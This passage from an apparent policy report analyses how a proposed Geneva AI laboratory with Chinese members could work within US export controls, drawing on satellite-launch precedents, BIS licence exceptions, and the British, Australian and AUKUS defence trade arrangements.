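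The next failure happened under a State Department licence. In January 1996 a monitor reported that key buildings at the launch site were unguarded and that classified material had been left unattended. The manager for Loral, the American company that built the Intelsat 708 satellite, admitted serious breaches but said little could be done in the three weeks before launch. On 15 February the rocket crashed into a village immediately after take-off. About 200 Chinese soldiers helped carry the larger pieces of debris.

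Insurers again demanded an outside review. A committee led by Loral met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing with no monitors present. In May, Loral sent China the committee's preliminary report without State Department approval. Loral maintained that the Chinese had found the cause, a defective solder joint, on their own and that it had passed on no significant technology.

Experts disagreed about how much China gained. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* cites a US interagency team that worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose faults, which could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable. The Senate committee found no evidence that American technology had reached China's deployed long-range missiles, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October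 1996 and the end of 2002, but that does not show whether American advice was the reason.

The effect on the programme was much clearer. After the *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes, Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department from March 1999 and added conditions for exports to China. China made one commercial launch in 1999 and none in the next three years. From September 2001, American sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan blocked further satellite exports. Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

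Guards could protect a satellite, but American engineers gave away knowledge when they tried to explain failures. Monitors who were present did not always prevent this. In 1994, with the monitors' approval, Martin Marietta engineers helped China assess a rocket motor that had failed two of its five tests. Lockheed Martin, which later absorbed the company, paid $13 million to settle charges over that work.

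### Supervised supercomputers and Gulf data centres

The United States has used similar supervision for computers. In the late 1980s it let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, though a less powerful one than India had wanted, with the manufacturer's staff on site to monitor its use. In 1993 the Clinton administration approved a Cray for China's weather service, also under supervision. A forecasting centre runs much the same programs every day, so a supervisor can notice an unusual job fairly easily. This would probably be harder in an AI laboratory, where unfamiliar jobs are normal.

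Recent agreements with Gulf companies rely more on promises and reporting. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, the two companies accepted a binding assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, an allowance larger than the whole Geneva lab, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

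The Gulf deals show that Washington will send large numbers of advanced chips abroad in return for assurances. But those assurances are meant partly to keep the chips away from China, whereas the Geneva lab would promise China a share. The founders could copy the inventories, audits and customer checks, but they would need different rules on who may use the machines.

### Guards at the Geneva lab

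The lab could have people authorised by Washington control the machine hall in Geneva. They would check every accelerator against an inventory, escort visitors and supervise the disposal of old chips. Researchers of all nationalities would submit their computing jobs from another building. This would largely address the fear that someone might remove chips and send them to China. If the suppliers' engineers also did the repairs and kept the confidential manuals, the lab would avoid most of the licences it might need to show chip designs to Chinese staff.

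Guards would not change how much computing power Chinese institutions receive. Their 2,000 H100s would still exceed the remote-access limit, so the lab's suppliers would still need an end-use licence. Supervision could strengthen the application, since BIS reviews these cases individually. A record of what Chinese users run would probably help more than guards, because BIS is worried about military work that a user could do remotely from Shanghai.

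In Switzerland, where the chips need no destination licence, guards would do little to reduce the other permissions the lab needs. They would be more useful in Malaysia or Singapore, where the United States fears that chips will be diverted. They might also persuade BIS to approve a site that it would otherwise refuse.

This arrangement would hinder research most when something broke. Large training runs fail often, and the cause may lie in the chips, the network or the code. If Chinese and American engineers looked for it together, they could repeat what happened after the satellite failures. If only the Americans looked, the Chinese engineers might wait days for an explanation they could not check.

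The lab could reduce this problem by having a fault-finding procedure licensed in advance, with named participants and a list of the data they may share. The British agreement has a similar provision, in which both governments agree to authorise the information needed to explain a failed launch, as far as national security permits. The Senate committee recommended trained monitors with secure funding and the authority to suspend work at any time, which would also suit the lab.

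### Giving China results but no part in development

China could also be a customer of the lab without helping to build its models. APT Satellite, a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state aerospace group, came close to such an arrangement after the Chinese launches ended. In January 2001 it ordered a satellite called Apstar 5 from Loral and planned to launch it on a Chinese rocket. Loral needed a technical assistance agreement even to discuss the satellite, and the State Department granted one that November.

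In September 2002 Loral bought half of the satellite for $115 million, and the partners booked a launch with Sea Launch, a company based in California. The Congressional Research Service thought Loral might need neither an export licence nor a presidential waiver if it kept control of the satellite and leased the capacity to APT. APT would get the communications it wanted, and Chinese engineers would not have to mount the satellite on a rocket.

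The Geneva lab could send its Chinese members research findings, safety reports or new medicines without employing Chinese staff, giving Chinese institutions computing time or sharing its model weights. It would then need no licences for Chinese computing time or for releasing controlled technology to Chinese employees. It would still have to check whether each report contained controlled technology, especially if the report dealt with weapons.

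Letting Chinese institutions query a finished model would be more useful to them but legally less certain. Every answer uses computing power, and it is unclear whether BIS would count this towards the remote-access limit. A cautious lab would ask BIS before letting Chinese queries use more than 757 H100s at once. Commerce could also restrict the model itself, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. If the model gave a Chinese user missile-guidance data, the lab could come under the ITAR. Users might also train a rival model on the answers, so the lab would have to limit the number of queries.

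The other members could then do their research with few export-control problems, but without Chinese scientists. China would have little reason to stop building its own advanced models in exchange for a service that the lab could withdraw. It also could not check for itself whether the lab was training models for American military use. The founders might let Chinese scientists test each finished model under supervision before its release. That would let China partly check the lab's safety claims, but not its training.

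### The four arrangements compared

The table assumes that BIS's rules stay as they were in December 2026 and that the lab does no weapons work.

| Arrangement | Precedent | Permissions it removes | Permissions it leaves | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | CERN | Those for sharing published papers, code and weights | Hardware; confidential chip documents; Chinese computing time above the limit | The lab cannot build models that are too dangerous to release |
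| Assemble finished parts | ITER | Chinese computing time in Geneva, if China uses its own machines; sharing of weights and private code | Each member's own hardware; any controlled knowledge needed to connect or check the parts | No shared training run; researchers cannot examine one another's models |
| Guard the machines | Chinese launches of American satellites; the 2020 US-UK agreement | Most releases of chip technology to staff | Hardware where the location requires a licence; Chinese computing time above the limit; joint fault-finding | Slow repairs; dependence on American guards and engineers |
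| Give China results only | Apstar 5 | Releases to Chinese staff; Chinese computing time, if China receives only written results | Hardware; controlled content in the results; possibly access to the model | No Chinese scientists in development; China cannot verify the training |

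## Permission through US licences and regulatory exceptions

The lab's suppliers will need American permission if Chinese institutions are to use more than 757 H100s at once, however the founders arrange the lab. The executive branch can give it without a treaty or a new law. It can license particular deliveries and users one by one, or write a licence exception that covers the lab's purchases for years.

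### Applying for a licence

Only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from there, so an American supplier such as Nvidia would apply for the first deliveries. The foreign party may also apply for a licence for a reexport or a transfer inside Switzerland. The lab could therefore apply in its own name to send a server to Lyon or to open its machines to Chinese users.

BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which normally have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, an interagency committee reviews the case, and a department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting time officials spend waiting for information from the applicant.

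Licensing officers would probably not decide alone on a laboratory founded by four governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access, so the founders would need support from both, as well as from Commerce.

Applications for advanced AI chips must include purchase orders, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. If the lab wanted a high-performance computer in China, it would also have to sign a security safeguard plan. The conditions on H200 sales to China are the best guide to what BIS would ask for in Geneva. They suggest it would want a list of Chinese users, a ceiling on their computing power, a ban on military work and perhaps a veto over who receives the weights. BIS might also want to send inspectors. Swiss criminal law forbids foreign officials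 to perform official acts in Switzerland without permission, so the founders should settle inspections with the Swiss government before they apply.

A licence usually lasts four years and covers only the items, quantities and parties it names. The lab could need a new application to add a faster chip or another Chinese institute. BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The lab could appeal within the Commerce Department, but it would have little chance in court, because most EAR decisions, like those under the ITAR, are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. After a suspension or revocation, the accelerators already in Geneva would stay there, but spares and upgrades would stop, and BIS would probably regard further Chinese use above the limit as unlicensed.

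### The exception for international inspectors

A licence exception would spare the lab most of these applications. The EAR already include Licence Exception GOV (§ 740.11), which covers governments and a few international bodies. The June 2026 text, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, has five main paragraphs.

Paragraph (a) allows exports of goods and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and to Euratom, which does similar work in Europe. Exporters may send them to the IAEA's offices in Vienna, Toronto and Tokyo, and to Euratom's in Luxembourg. Inspectors may then take the equipment to any country for their official work, as long as they keep control of it and return it when it becomes obsolete.

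Paragraph (d) gives similar permission to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. It also covers knowledge, so inspectors may look at controlled American equipment at an inspection site and have an American explain it to them, and Americans may apply abroad what they learned at home.

China belongs to both the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation, and neither paragraph excludes Chinese inspectors. Without BIS's permission, nationals of Country Group E:1, which includes Iran and North Korea, may not "physically or computationally access" a computer upgraded beyond a set performance level with processor boards exported under GOV. The ban covers logging in from another country as well as entering the machine room. BIS could use the same wording to keep particular users off the lab's computers.

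The Geneva lab cannot use either paragraph because it does not carry out inspections. There would be a stronger case for a similar exception for the inspectors in the MIRI draft. Still, the two paragraphs show that BIS can write an exception for an organisation to which China belongs, at least when the organisation has a narrow job and keeps control of the equipment.

### The exception for American government programmes

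The lab's best chance under the present rules is paragraph (b). It lets a US department send goods abroad to carry out a programme with foreign governments or international organisations, if the programme is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". If the President put the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, in charge of American participation, the department could ship accelerators to Geneva for the programme. It could not forward chips that the lab had bought, because paragraph (b) does not apply when a department acts as a shipping agent for somebody else.

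A private company such as Nvidia may also export goods in support of such a programme, on four conditions:

1. **The agreement is in force.** If the programme rests on an arrangement instead of an agreement, the arrangement must already be operating.
2. **The responsible agency has authorised the exporter in writing.** The head of the agency, or someone designated for the task, must state which items may go, who will receive and use them, and any restrictions, including restrictions on releasing technology to foreigners.
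3. **The exporter has a contract with a US department or agency.** The contract must be for supplying the items in furtherance of the agreement.
4. **The items are not controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons.**

Accelerators meet the fourth condition, although some equipment for a biology project might not. Under the contract condition, Nvidia would have to sell the chips to the Energy Department, or at least sign a contract with it, so France, Japan and China might pay their shares of a $625 million order through an American department. The written authorisation would also move the most important decision from BIS to the Secretary of Energy, who would choose the Chinese institutions by name.

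Two other provisions in paragraph (b) are shorter and appear even broader. One covers any item sent abroad on a written request or directive from the Defense or Energy Department. The other covers microelectronics that a company exports under a contract with a US agency, if the contract provides for the export. An administration that wanted to move quickly might try to supply the whole lab under a letter from the Energy Department, but critics could object that officials had used a routine administrative rule to settle a major question of China policy.

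The lab would still have to resolve three legal doubts. It must have some basis in American law to count as a programme "authorized by law". BIS could decide that the lab's founding agreement meets this test, as it did with NASA's Space Act Agreements. The President's signature alone might not be enough, especially if no department had money or legal authority for the project.

The opening of paragraph (b) is a more awkward obstacle. It excludes international organisations "in which the United States participates" from the definition of a US agency, and adds that exporters may not ship to them except for the personal use of American representatives. The Geneva lab would be such an organisation. Yet the provision for contractors expressly covers programmes with an international organisation. The sensible reading is that the opening stops an organisation from falsely claiming to be part of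 the US government, while the later provision covers genuine joint programmes. But a supplier with an order for $625 million of chips would want BIS to confirm this in writing. The founders could also avoid the problem by creating a joint programme without a separate legal organisation, as the space station partners did.

An exception that allows a delivery to Geneva may not allow the Chinese use that follows. The remote-access rule is an end-use control, and such controls often have their own lists of exceptions. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes how, in April 2024, BIS changed the list for an earlier control on advanced chips. For GOV to be of much use to a Swiss site, § 744.24 itself would therefore have to allow it.

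### Why Chinese membership rules out the exception for friendly governments

Paragraph (c) covers some intergovernmental bodies as well as governments, but not a body that has China as a member. It allows agencies of "cooperating governments" to receive many controlled goods for official use without a licence. Cooperating governments are those in Country Group A:1, which includes France and Japan, plus Singapore and Taiwan. A civil intergovernmental organisation, such as the European Space Agency, counts as a cooperating government only if every member is one. The United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify because their membership is wider.

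China is not a cooperating government, so the lab does not qualify for the exception while China is a member, even if China has only a small share of the vote. MacAskill's plan starts with the United States and eight friendly countries, so the lab might qualify at first, but it would lose the exception when China joined. It might not qualify even at first, because the plan gives 10% of the equity to all countries in good standing, and BIS could treat those countries as members.

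Even a lab without China as a member could not bring in everything under paragraph (c), whose exclusions include some encryption items. This is a problem because related encryption entries cover certain AI servers.

### The space station's 45-day exception

Paragraph (e), for the International Space Station, addresses a much smaller problem than the joint lab's, though it may look like the closest precedent. It covers only goods that the station needs on short notice and that are classified under 9A004, the entry for spacecraft and related equipment. The exporter must have them at a launch site in France, Japan, Kazakhstan or Russia, ready for final packing, within 45 days of receiving complete documentation.

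If a launch is delayed, the goods may stay at the site for six months. The exporter can ask BIS for six more, and the request counts as approved if BIS does not reply within 30 days. Parts that foreign manufacturers will build into other station hardware do not qualify.

Russia's place on the list may also have less effect than it seems to. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, the July 2026 text of § 740.2, blocks exceptions for goods that need a licence under the Russian sanctions unless the sanctions rules allow those exceptions. BIS could similarly leave an exception for the lab in the regulations but make it useless by changing another section.

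A fast route for urgent supplies would be useful to a computing laboratory, because accelerators fail regularly and an idle cluster is expensive.

### Whether advanced chips may use GOV at all

Section 740.2 limits which exceptions exporters can use for advanced chips bound for China, most other countries of concern, or a Chinese-headquartered entity anywhere. It allows exporters to use only paragraph (b) of the GOV exception for these chips, so inspectors could not rely on paragraph (a) to take an advanced AI server to China. The limit does not apply to chips that the lab owns in Geneva, provided BIS does not regard the lab as Chinese-headquartered. GOV would cover chips for a Chinese institute's own office there only under paragraph (b).

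The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended this part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in November 2026, but the amendment probably did not affect paragraph (b). BIS already allowed paragraph (b) to be used for advanced chips in the December 2024 text, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, so the repeal of that rule gave BIS no reason to remove it.

Section 740.2 also rules out any licence exception if a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, which names foreign organisations whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. It rules out exceptions for items under another agency's exclusive control too, so GOV could never authorise the release of anything on the State Department's Munitions List.

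Other existing exceptions offer little help. Licence Exception Advanced Computing Authorized covers certain transfers inside China and to Chinese-headquartered entities, but BIS created it for less sensitive transactions. Licence Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing survived the November repeal, but it does not cover training a model. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that it covers the development, production or storage of chips.

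### A new paragraph for the lab

BIS could add a paragraph (f) to GOV for the joint lab rather than stretch paragraph (b) to cover it. The table sketches the clauses paragraph (f) might contain and lists the existing rule that each one follows.

| Clause | Proposed rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible items | Advanced accelerators and servers, with the software and manuals needed to install, run and repair them | Paragraph (d), which covers technology for operating and repairing inspectors' equipment |
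| Sites | Machine halls that BIS has named, under the lab's effective control | The addresses in paragraph (a) and the control requirement in (d) |
| Users | The lab's permanent staff from all member countries, and Chinese institutions on an agreed list; the institutions together may use up to 10% of the installed computing power at any moment | The written authorisation in paragraph (b) |
| Urgent spares | Replacement of failed chips within 45 days; the lab returns or destroys the old ones | The short-notice rule in paragraph (e) |
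| Records | An inventory of chips and a log of who ran each job, kept for five years, with a yearly report to BIS | The EAR's general record-keeping rules |
| Exclusions | Technology for designing or making chips; military, intelligence and weapons work; organisations on the Entity List or Unverified List; nationals of E:1 countries | Paragraph (a), § 740.2 and the end-use controls |
| Retired machines | Destruction, return to the United States or a separate licence | Paragraph (a) |

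Paragraph (f) would have to state that it overrides the remote-access requirement in § 744.24. Otherwise it would permit deliveries to Geneva, most of which need no licence anyway, but computing time for Chinese users would still be subject to that requirement. BIS would also have to amend § 740.2 for the exception to cover machines owned by a Chinese member.

The clause on sites could also borrow from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) programme for validated end users, which lets approved organisations receive listed items without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres. A similar approval would let BIS examine the lab's security once and then check it at intervals.

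Washington and Beijing would probably argue most about the 10% limit. A percentage doesn't need updating when the lab buys faster chips, but it also lets China's computing power grow. BIS has preferred fixed limits. Kelley Drye notes that one exception under the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary foreign customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year. That is 1,699 H100s but only 747 of the faster B200s. A compromise might combine a percentage with a fixed ceiling that the members review each year.

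The exception should define eligible items by control-list entry, not by product name, so that it does not go out of date as NASA's comprehensive licence did.

A log would help BIS check who used the machines, but it would not always show why. A map-maker or an air force could use a model trained to find objects in photographs. The lab would need staff who could question unusual jobs, and BIS would probably insist on seeing the records those staff kept.

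### What the executive may do under the Export Control Reform Act

BIS would issue paragraph (f) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the EAR. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule that postpones another set of controls, sets out the main powers under the Act. Section 1753 authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Section 1754 authorises lists of controlled users and uses, and any other action necessary to carry out the Act that is "not otherwise prohibited by law". Section 1762(a) lets BIS make such changes without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

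An exception could therefore take effect on the day BIS publishes it. BIS has also written exceptions for a single foreign-policy purpose, such as the "Syria Peace and Prosperity" exception listed in Lexaris' *License Exceptions*.

However, the words "not otherwise prohibited by law" mean that BIS cannot use the Act to override other statutes. BIS could not release ITAR-controlled data, which would need the State Department's approval and a separate waiver for China. Nor could it permit nuclear cooperation that the Atomic Energy Act forbids, or lift the Justice Department's limits on sensitive data about Americans. NASA would still have to obey the Wolf Amendment.

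The Act also makes it US policy to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military at the expense of American security. BIS would have to explain why giving China a share of a powerful computer is consistent with that policy. It could point to supervision and to the safety benefits of joint research. A court would be unlikely to second-guess that explanation, but Congress might. The House passed its remote-access bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so that chamber would have plenty of votes to override a generous exception.

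### What the next administration could take away

An administration can remove a licence exception as easily as it can create one. Section 740.2 allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice on national-security or foreign-policy grounds. BIS may also stop a shipment at any stage and order a ship to unload the goods at any port of call. The AI Diffusion Rule lost its force within four months of publication, after a change of president.

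The United States can withdraw standing permissions, even from companies based in friendly countries. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published removals from its validated end-user programme together with its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Introl reports that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix later lost their standing authorisations for chipmaking tools and received annual licences instead. A laboratory with a Chinese member is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

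Relief can also be too brief to plan a research programme around. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) describes a temporary general licence that exempted some joint ventures and some companies in allied countries for two months. BIS then suspended the whole rule for a year and, in November 2026, extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends, a Chinese institute that is not on the Entity List could need a licence because of who owns it.

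Paragraph (f) could reduce the damage from revocation by requiring 180 days' notice, except after a serious breach, and by letting current training runs finish. A later administration could repeal that promise too, but it would have to do so openly and explain itself to France and Japan. The founders could also apply for an individual licence as a backup. The licence would help if BIS withdrew the exception as part of a general reform, but not if the President wanted China out of the lab.

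A stock of spare chips would keep the existing machines running. If one accelerator in twenty failed each year, a two-year supply would be about 2,000 chips and cost about $62 million. But the lab would still fall behind companies that could buy newer hardware. Spares would also not help Chinese users whose permission had ended.

For China, the more valuable protection is to receive results as the work proceeds. The founding agreement could give every member the lab's findings at fixed intervals, along with the weights if the members have agreed to share them. China would then lose future work after a revocation but keep what it had already paid for. Washington might resist this arrangement because it could not take the weights back.

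The United States could also promise compensation, preferably by depositing the money in a Swiss account beforehand, though Congress would have to provide it. China could protect itself without anyone's consent by paying for computing time only after receiving it and by contributing its data and models in stages. China would then lose less if a new president withdrew permission, but the other founders would have to pay more of the cost of building the lab.

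## Writing an exemption into the treaty

A treaty could protect the lab from a change of US administration better than a licence exception could, but only if the treaty's wording and the way the United States approves it give it force in American law. MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on export controls, so the founders of the Geneva lab would have to write one.

### What a treaty can change in American law

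In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present have approved and the President has ratified. They call other binding agreements executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) also describes political commitments, which have no legal force and leave existing law as it is.

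A treaty can bind the United States under international law without changing domestic law. If the treaty is self-executing, American courts and agencies can apply it directly, and it ranks equally with a federal statute. If it is not, Congress has to pass a law to put it into effect, or an agency has to issue regulations under its existing powers.

When a self-executing treaty and a statute conflict, the later one prevails. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), sugar importers relied on a treaty with the Dominican Republic to avoid a customs duty. They lost because Congress had imposed the duty after the treaty was made.

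This rule would give the lab some protection. BIS's chip controls are regulations, which rank below statutes, so a self-executing exemption would override them and BIS could not undo it with a new regulation. But if Congress later banned chip sales to any organisation with a Chinese member, American suppliers would have to obey, even though the United States would be breaking its promise to the other founders.

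The wording matters because of *Medellín v. Texas*. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor Bush's instruction was directly enforceable federal law. The United States was obliged to obey the judgment, but no statute or self-executing treaty had made that obligation part of domestic law.

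A founding treaty in which members merely "undertake to facilitate" deliveries to Geneva would probably fail in the same way. Nvidia could not use that promise as a defence if it shipped chips without a licence. The President would be in a stronger position than Bush was, because Congress has already given the executive power over exports. BIS could carry out the promise by regulation, but a later administration could revoke the regulation.

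### Treaties and executive agreements

The founders could also use an executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds vote. Gantt's *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* distinguishes three kinds according to what Congress does.

| Form | Who approves it | Effect on earlier US statutes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Overrides them where they conflict | The British and Australian defence trade treaties, as signed |
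| Treaty that is not self-executing | Two-thirds of the senators present | None until Congress implements it | The same two treaties, as the Senate approved them |
| Agreement that Congress approves afterwards | A majority in both houses | Whatever the approving law provides | The World Trade Organization agreement |
| Agreement that Congress authorises beforehand | The President, under an existing statute | Normally none beyond what that statute allows | The 1988 space station agreement |
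| Presidential agreement | The President alone | Normally none | Military arrangements the President makes as commander-in-chief |

For the 1988 space station agreement, the US government relied on the law that founded NASA and on a newer NASA statute, partly because it doubted it could win two-thirds of the Senate in time. The founding law referred to agreements made "with the advice and consent of the Senate", but when President Eisenhower signed it, he declared that he could also make less formal arrangements.

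The station agreement conflicted with American law on one point, the secrecy of patent applications, and Congress passed legislation to remove the conflict. The agreement deferred to national law on export controls, so no legislation was needed there. The 1998 agreement that brought in Russia kept the patent clause word for word, and Gantt concludes that the new agreement required no further legislation on patent secrecy.

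No statute authorises a joint AI lab in the way that NASA's laws covered the space station. For a binding exemption, the founders therefore need either a treaty approved by 67 votes in a full Senate or a statute passed by a majority in both houses. The statute has the lower formal threshold, but ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes.

### The defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia

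The United States has twice tried to write an export exemption into a treaty, signing defence trade treaties with the United Kingdom in June 2007 and with Australia that September. Both treaties were meant to save time. American officials received several thousand arms-licence requests a year for the two countries and granted virtually all of them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia* (2010).

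An easier route had already failed. Since 2000, American law had let the President exempt a country from arms licensing if it agreed to adopt export controls "at least comparable" to those of the United States. The United States reached agreements with Britain and Australia in 2003, but neither met that standard. As an EU member, Britain could not give a blanket promise to block re-exports to other countries, and Australian law was not well suited to restricting transfers between companies inside Australia. Congress did not pass the law that would have let the agreements take effect anyway.

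The treaties avoided this problem by using secrecy law. Britain and Australia would treat American arms and technical data as classified information, so anyone who passed them on without permission would break the rules on official secrets. Britain could then stop re-exports to the rest of the EU without breaching its EU obligations.

A company could send something without a licence if it met four conditions:

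- **People.** The sender and the recipient both belonged to an "approved community". Both governments had to vet the British or Australian members.
- **Purpose.** The transfer served a joint military or counter-terrorism operation, an agreed joint programme, or the needs of one of the governments.
- **Item.** It was not on a list of exclusions. These covered major missile technology, chemical and biological weapons items, nuclear-weapons design, stealth technology, satellites and shoulder-fired missiles, among other things.
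- **Onward transfer.** It stayed within the approved community unless both governments agreed otherwise.

### What the Senate changed

The State Department's covering letter in U.S. *Senate Treaty Document 110-7* (2007) described the British treaty as self-executing, as did the preambles of both treaties. The administration wanted to avoid legislation, which would have had to pass the House as well.

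The Foreign Relations Committee objected that a treaty had perhaps never contained such a statement, and that the Senate and the President normally settle the question together. It also worried about enforcement, because the treaties replaced parts of the Arms Export Control Act and a company that abused the exemption might argue that the Act's penalties no longer applied to it. The administration produced several drafts of regulations to avoid needing a statute, but finally agreed to support legislation.

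The committee recommended that the Senate approve both treaties with a declaration that they were not self-executing, "notwithstanding the statement in the preamble to the contrary". *U.S. Senate Approves Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties* (2011), a note in an international law journal, contrasts this with *Medellín*, where the Supreme Court had called a treaty's own language "rather important" in deciding whether it is self-executing. The lab's founders therefore could not count on the Senate to accept a statement in their treaty that it was self-executing.

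For the British treaty, the committee proposed nine conditions, seven understandings and three declarations. For example, the President had to certify that officials could check how recipients used the goods and that Britain had changed its own regulations. Congress had to receive 30 days' notice before the President removed anything from the exclusion list. The committee also wanted the implementing statute to fix the exclusions for weapons of mass destruction and to require a new law for any substantive change to the detailed arrangements under the treaties.

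Congress passed the implementing law in 2010, almost three years after the treaties reached the Senate. The committee regretted the delay and thought the administration could have avoided much of it by consulting senators during the negotiations. The British treaty took effect in April 2012 and the Australian one in 2013.

### Why companies made little use of the treaties

*The trojan submarine* (Esau, 2024) reports that companies allegedly rarely used the treaties. None of the three governments required reports on the treaties' use, so there are no good figures. Naval Technology reports that Australia used its treaty more widely.

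In *How to Expand Defense Trade Cooperation Between the U.S., the United Kingdom*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bromund and Kochis (2017) blame burdensome rules on marking goods, the number of excluded technologies and the difficulty of joining the approved communities. They find the treaties suitable for simple transactions but awkward for complex projects, which were supposed to benefit most. Esau adds that because the treaties covered only government uses, they were unattractive to companies that also wanted to sell elsewhere.

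These problems would affect an AI lab at least as much. Its researchers would exchange code and data every day, so an exemption that required them to mark and record each transfer could slow them down more than a broad licence would.

### The 2024 exemption

The same three countries tried again after forming AUKUS in 2021, a security partnership that covers submarines and advanced military technology, including AI. In December 2023 Congress ordered the President to exempt Britain and Australia from most arms licensing once their export controls met the comparability test. The State Department certified in August 2024 that both did, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It did not need a new treaty, although an exchange of notes with Britain took effect that August and is printed in the UK Government's *Defence Trade Cooperation in Support of AUKUS* (2024).

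Companies approved as "authorized users" can now trade most defence items with one another inside the three countries without a licence. By December 2025 there were more than 700 such users in Britain and Australia, according to the State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department checked licence requests over three months and found that about 18% involved excluded technology and would still need a licence. It decided those requests in 16.6 days on average.

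By those figures, the exemption could cover about four in five requests, but the remaining fifth may matter more than its size suggests. A researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) complained of "an exemption from the exemption" that covered many of the most relevant technologies. A year after the exemption began, Fred Thomas, a member of the British parliament's defence committee, said that companies felt they "still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). More companies have joined since. Congress has also loosened the exemption so that large exports under it no longer require notice to Congress, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

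### Why the precedents depend on comparable controls

Both exemptions moved the controls to Britain and Australia instead of removing them. The treaties relied on the two countries' secrecy laws, and the 2024 exemption relied on their export laws. Despite objections from its universities, Australia passed legislation in 2024 that restricts the release of some technology to foreigners, much like the American deemed-export rule. Britain made it easier to prosecute people who leak ITAR-controlled data.

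Even close allies can lose an exemption. Canada has had one since 1954, but in 1999 the State Department identified 19 criminal cases in which American defence items had improperly gone to Canada or on to other countries. Esau writes that the department revoked the exemption, while the Congressional Research Service says it only removed several kinds of item from the exemption. Canada strengthened its controls, and the United States widened the exemption again in 2001.

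To pass the same test, China would have to ask the United States before re-exporting American items, obtain binding promises from Chinese users and share export records with American investigators. It would then be enforcing American restrictions on its own institutes and armed forces, even though its counter-sanctions laws punish people for doing so.

The test is part of arms-export law, so it would not legally prevent Congress from exempting AI chips, which fall under the EAR. The lab might also meet the test's purpose at a single site. Britain used its secrecy law to fill gaps in its export law, and the lab could likewise use guards, access rules and Swiss law to protect American equipment in Geneva. These measures would not protect anything sent on to Shanghai.

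### What the lab's immunity would and would not do

International organisations usually have some immunity from national courts, which protects them from lawsuits and searches. Export law would still bind the lab's suppliers, even if the lab itself had this immunity.

In the United States, a 1945 law gives immunity to international organisations that the President designates. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this is the same immunity from suit that foreign governments have, which generally does not cover commercial activities. The founding treaty could grant broader immunity. An agreement with Switzerland could also protect the lab's offices and records, so that BIS could not obtain the access logs without the lab's consent.

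Nvidia would have no such protection. If it shipped accelerators to Geneva without a licence it needed, the US government could prosecute it, whatever the lab's status. American engineers would have at most limited immunity for official acts, and governments often withhold even that from their own citizens. BIS could also stop the lab's supplies without suing anyone.

Immunity might even make a licence harder to get, because BIS would be reluctant to rely on conditions it could not enforce. For a similar reason, American contractors tried to override the European Space Agency's immunity in their space station agreements. The lab could keep its general immunity but agree in advance to inspections of its chips and access logs.

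The lab's immunity, if China recognised it, might also block a Chinese lawsuit against the lab for obeying an American licence. It would not protect the Beijing computing centre that closed the accounts of scientists from the Xi'an institute.

### A clause that defers to national law

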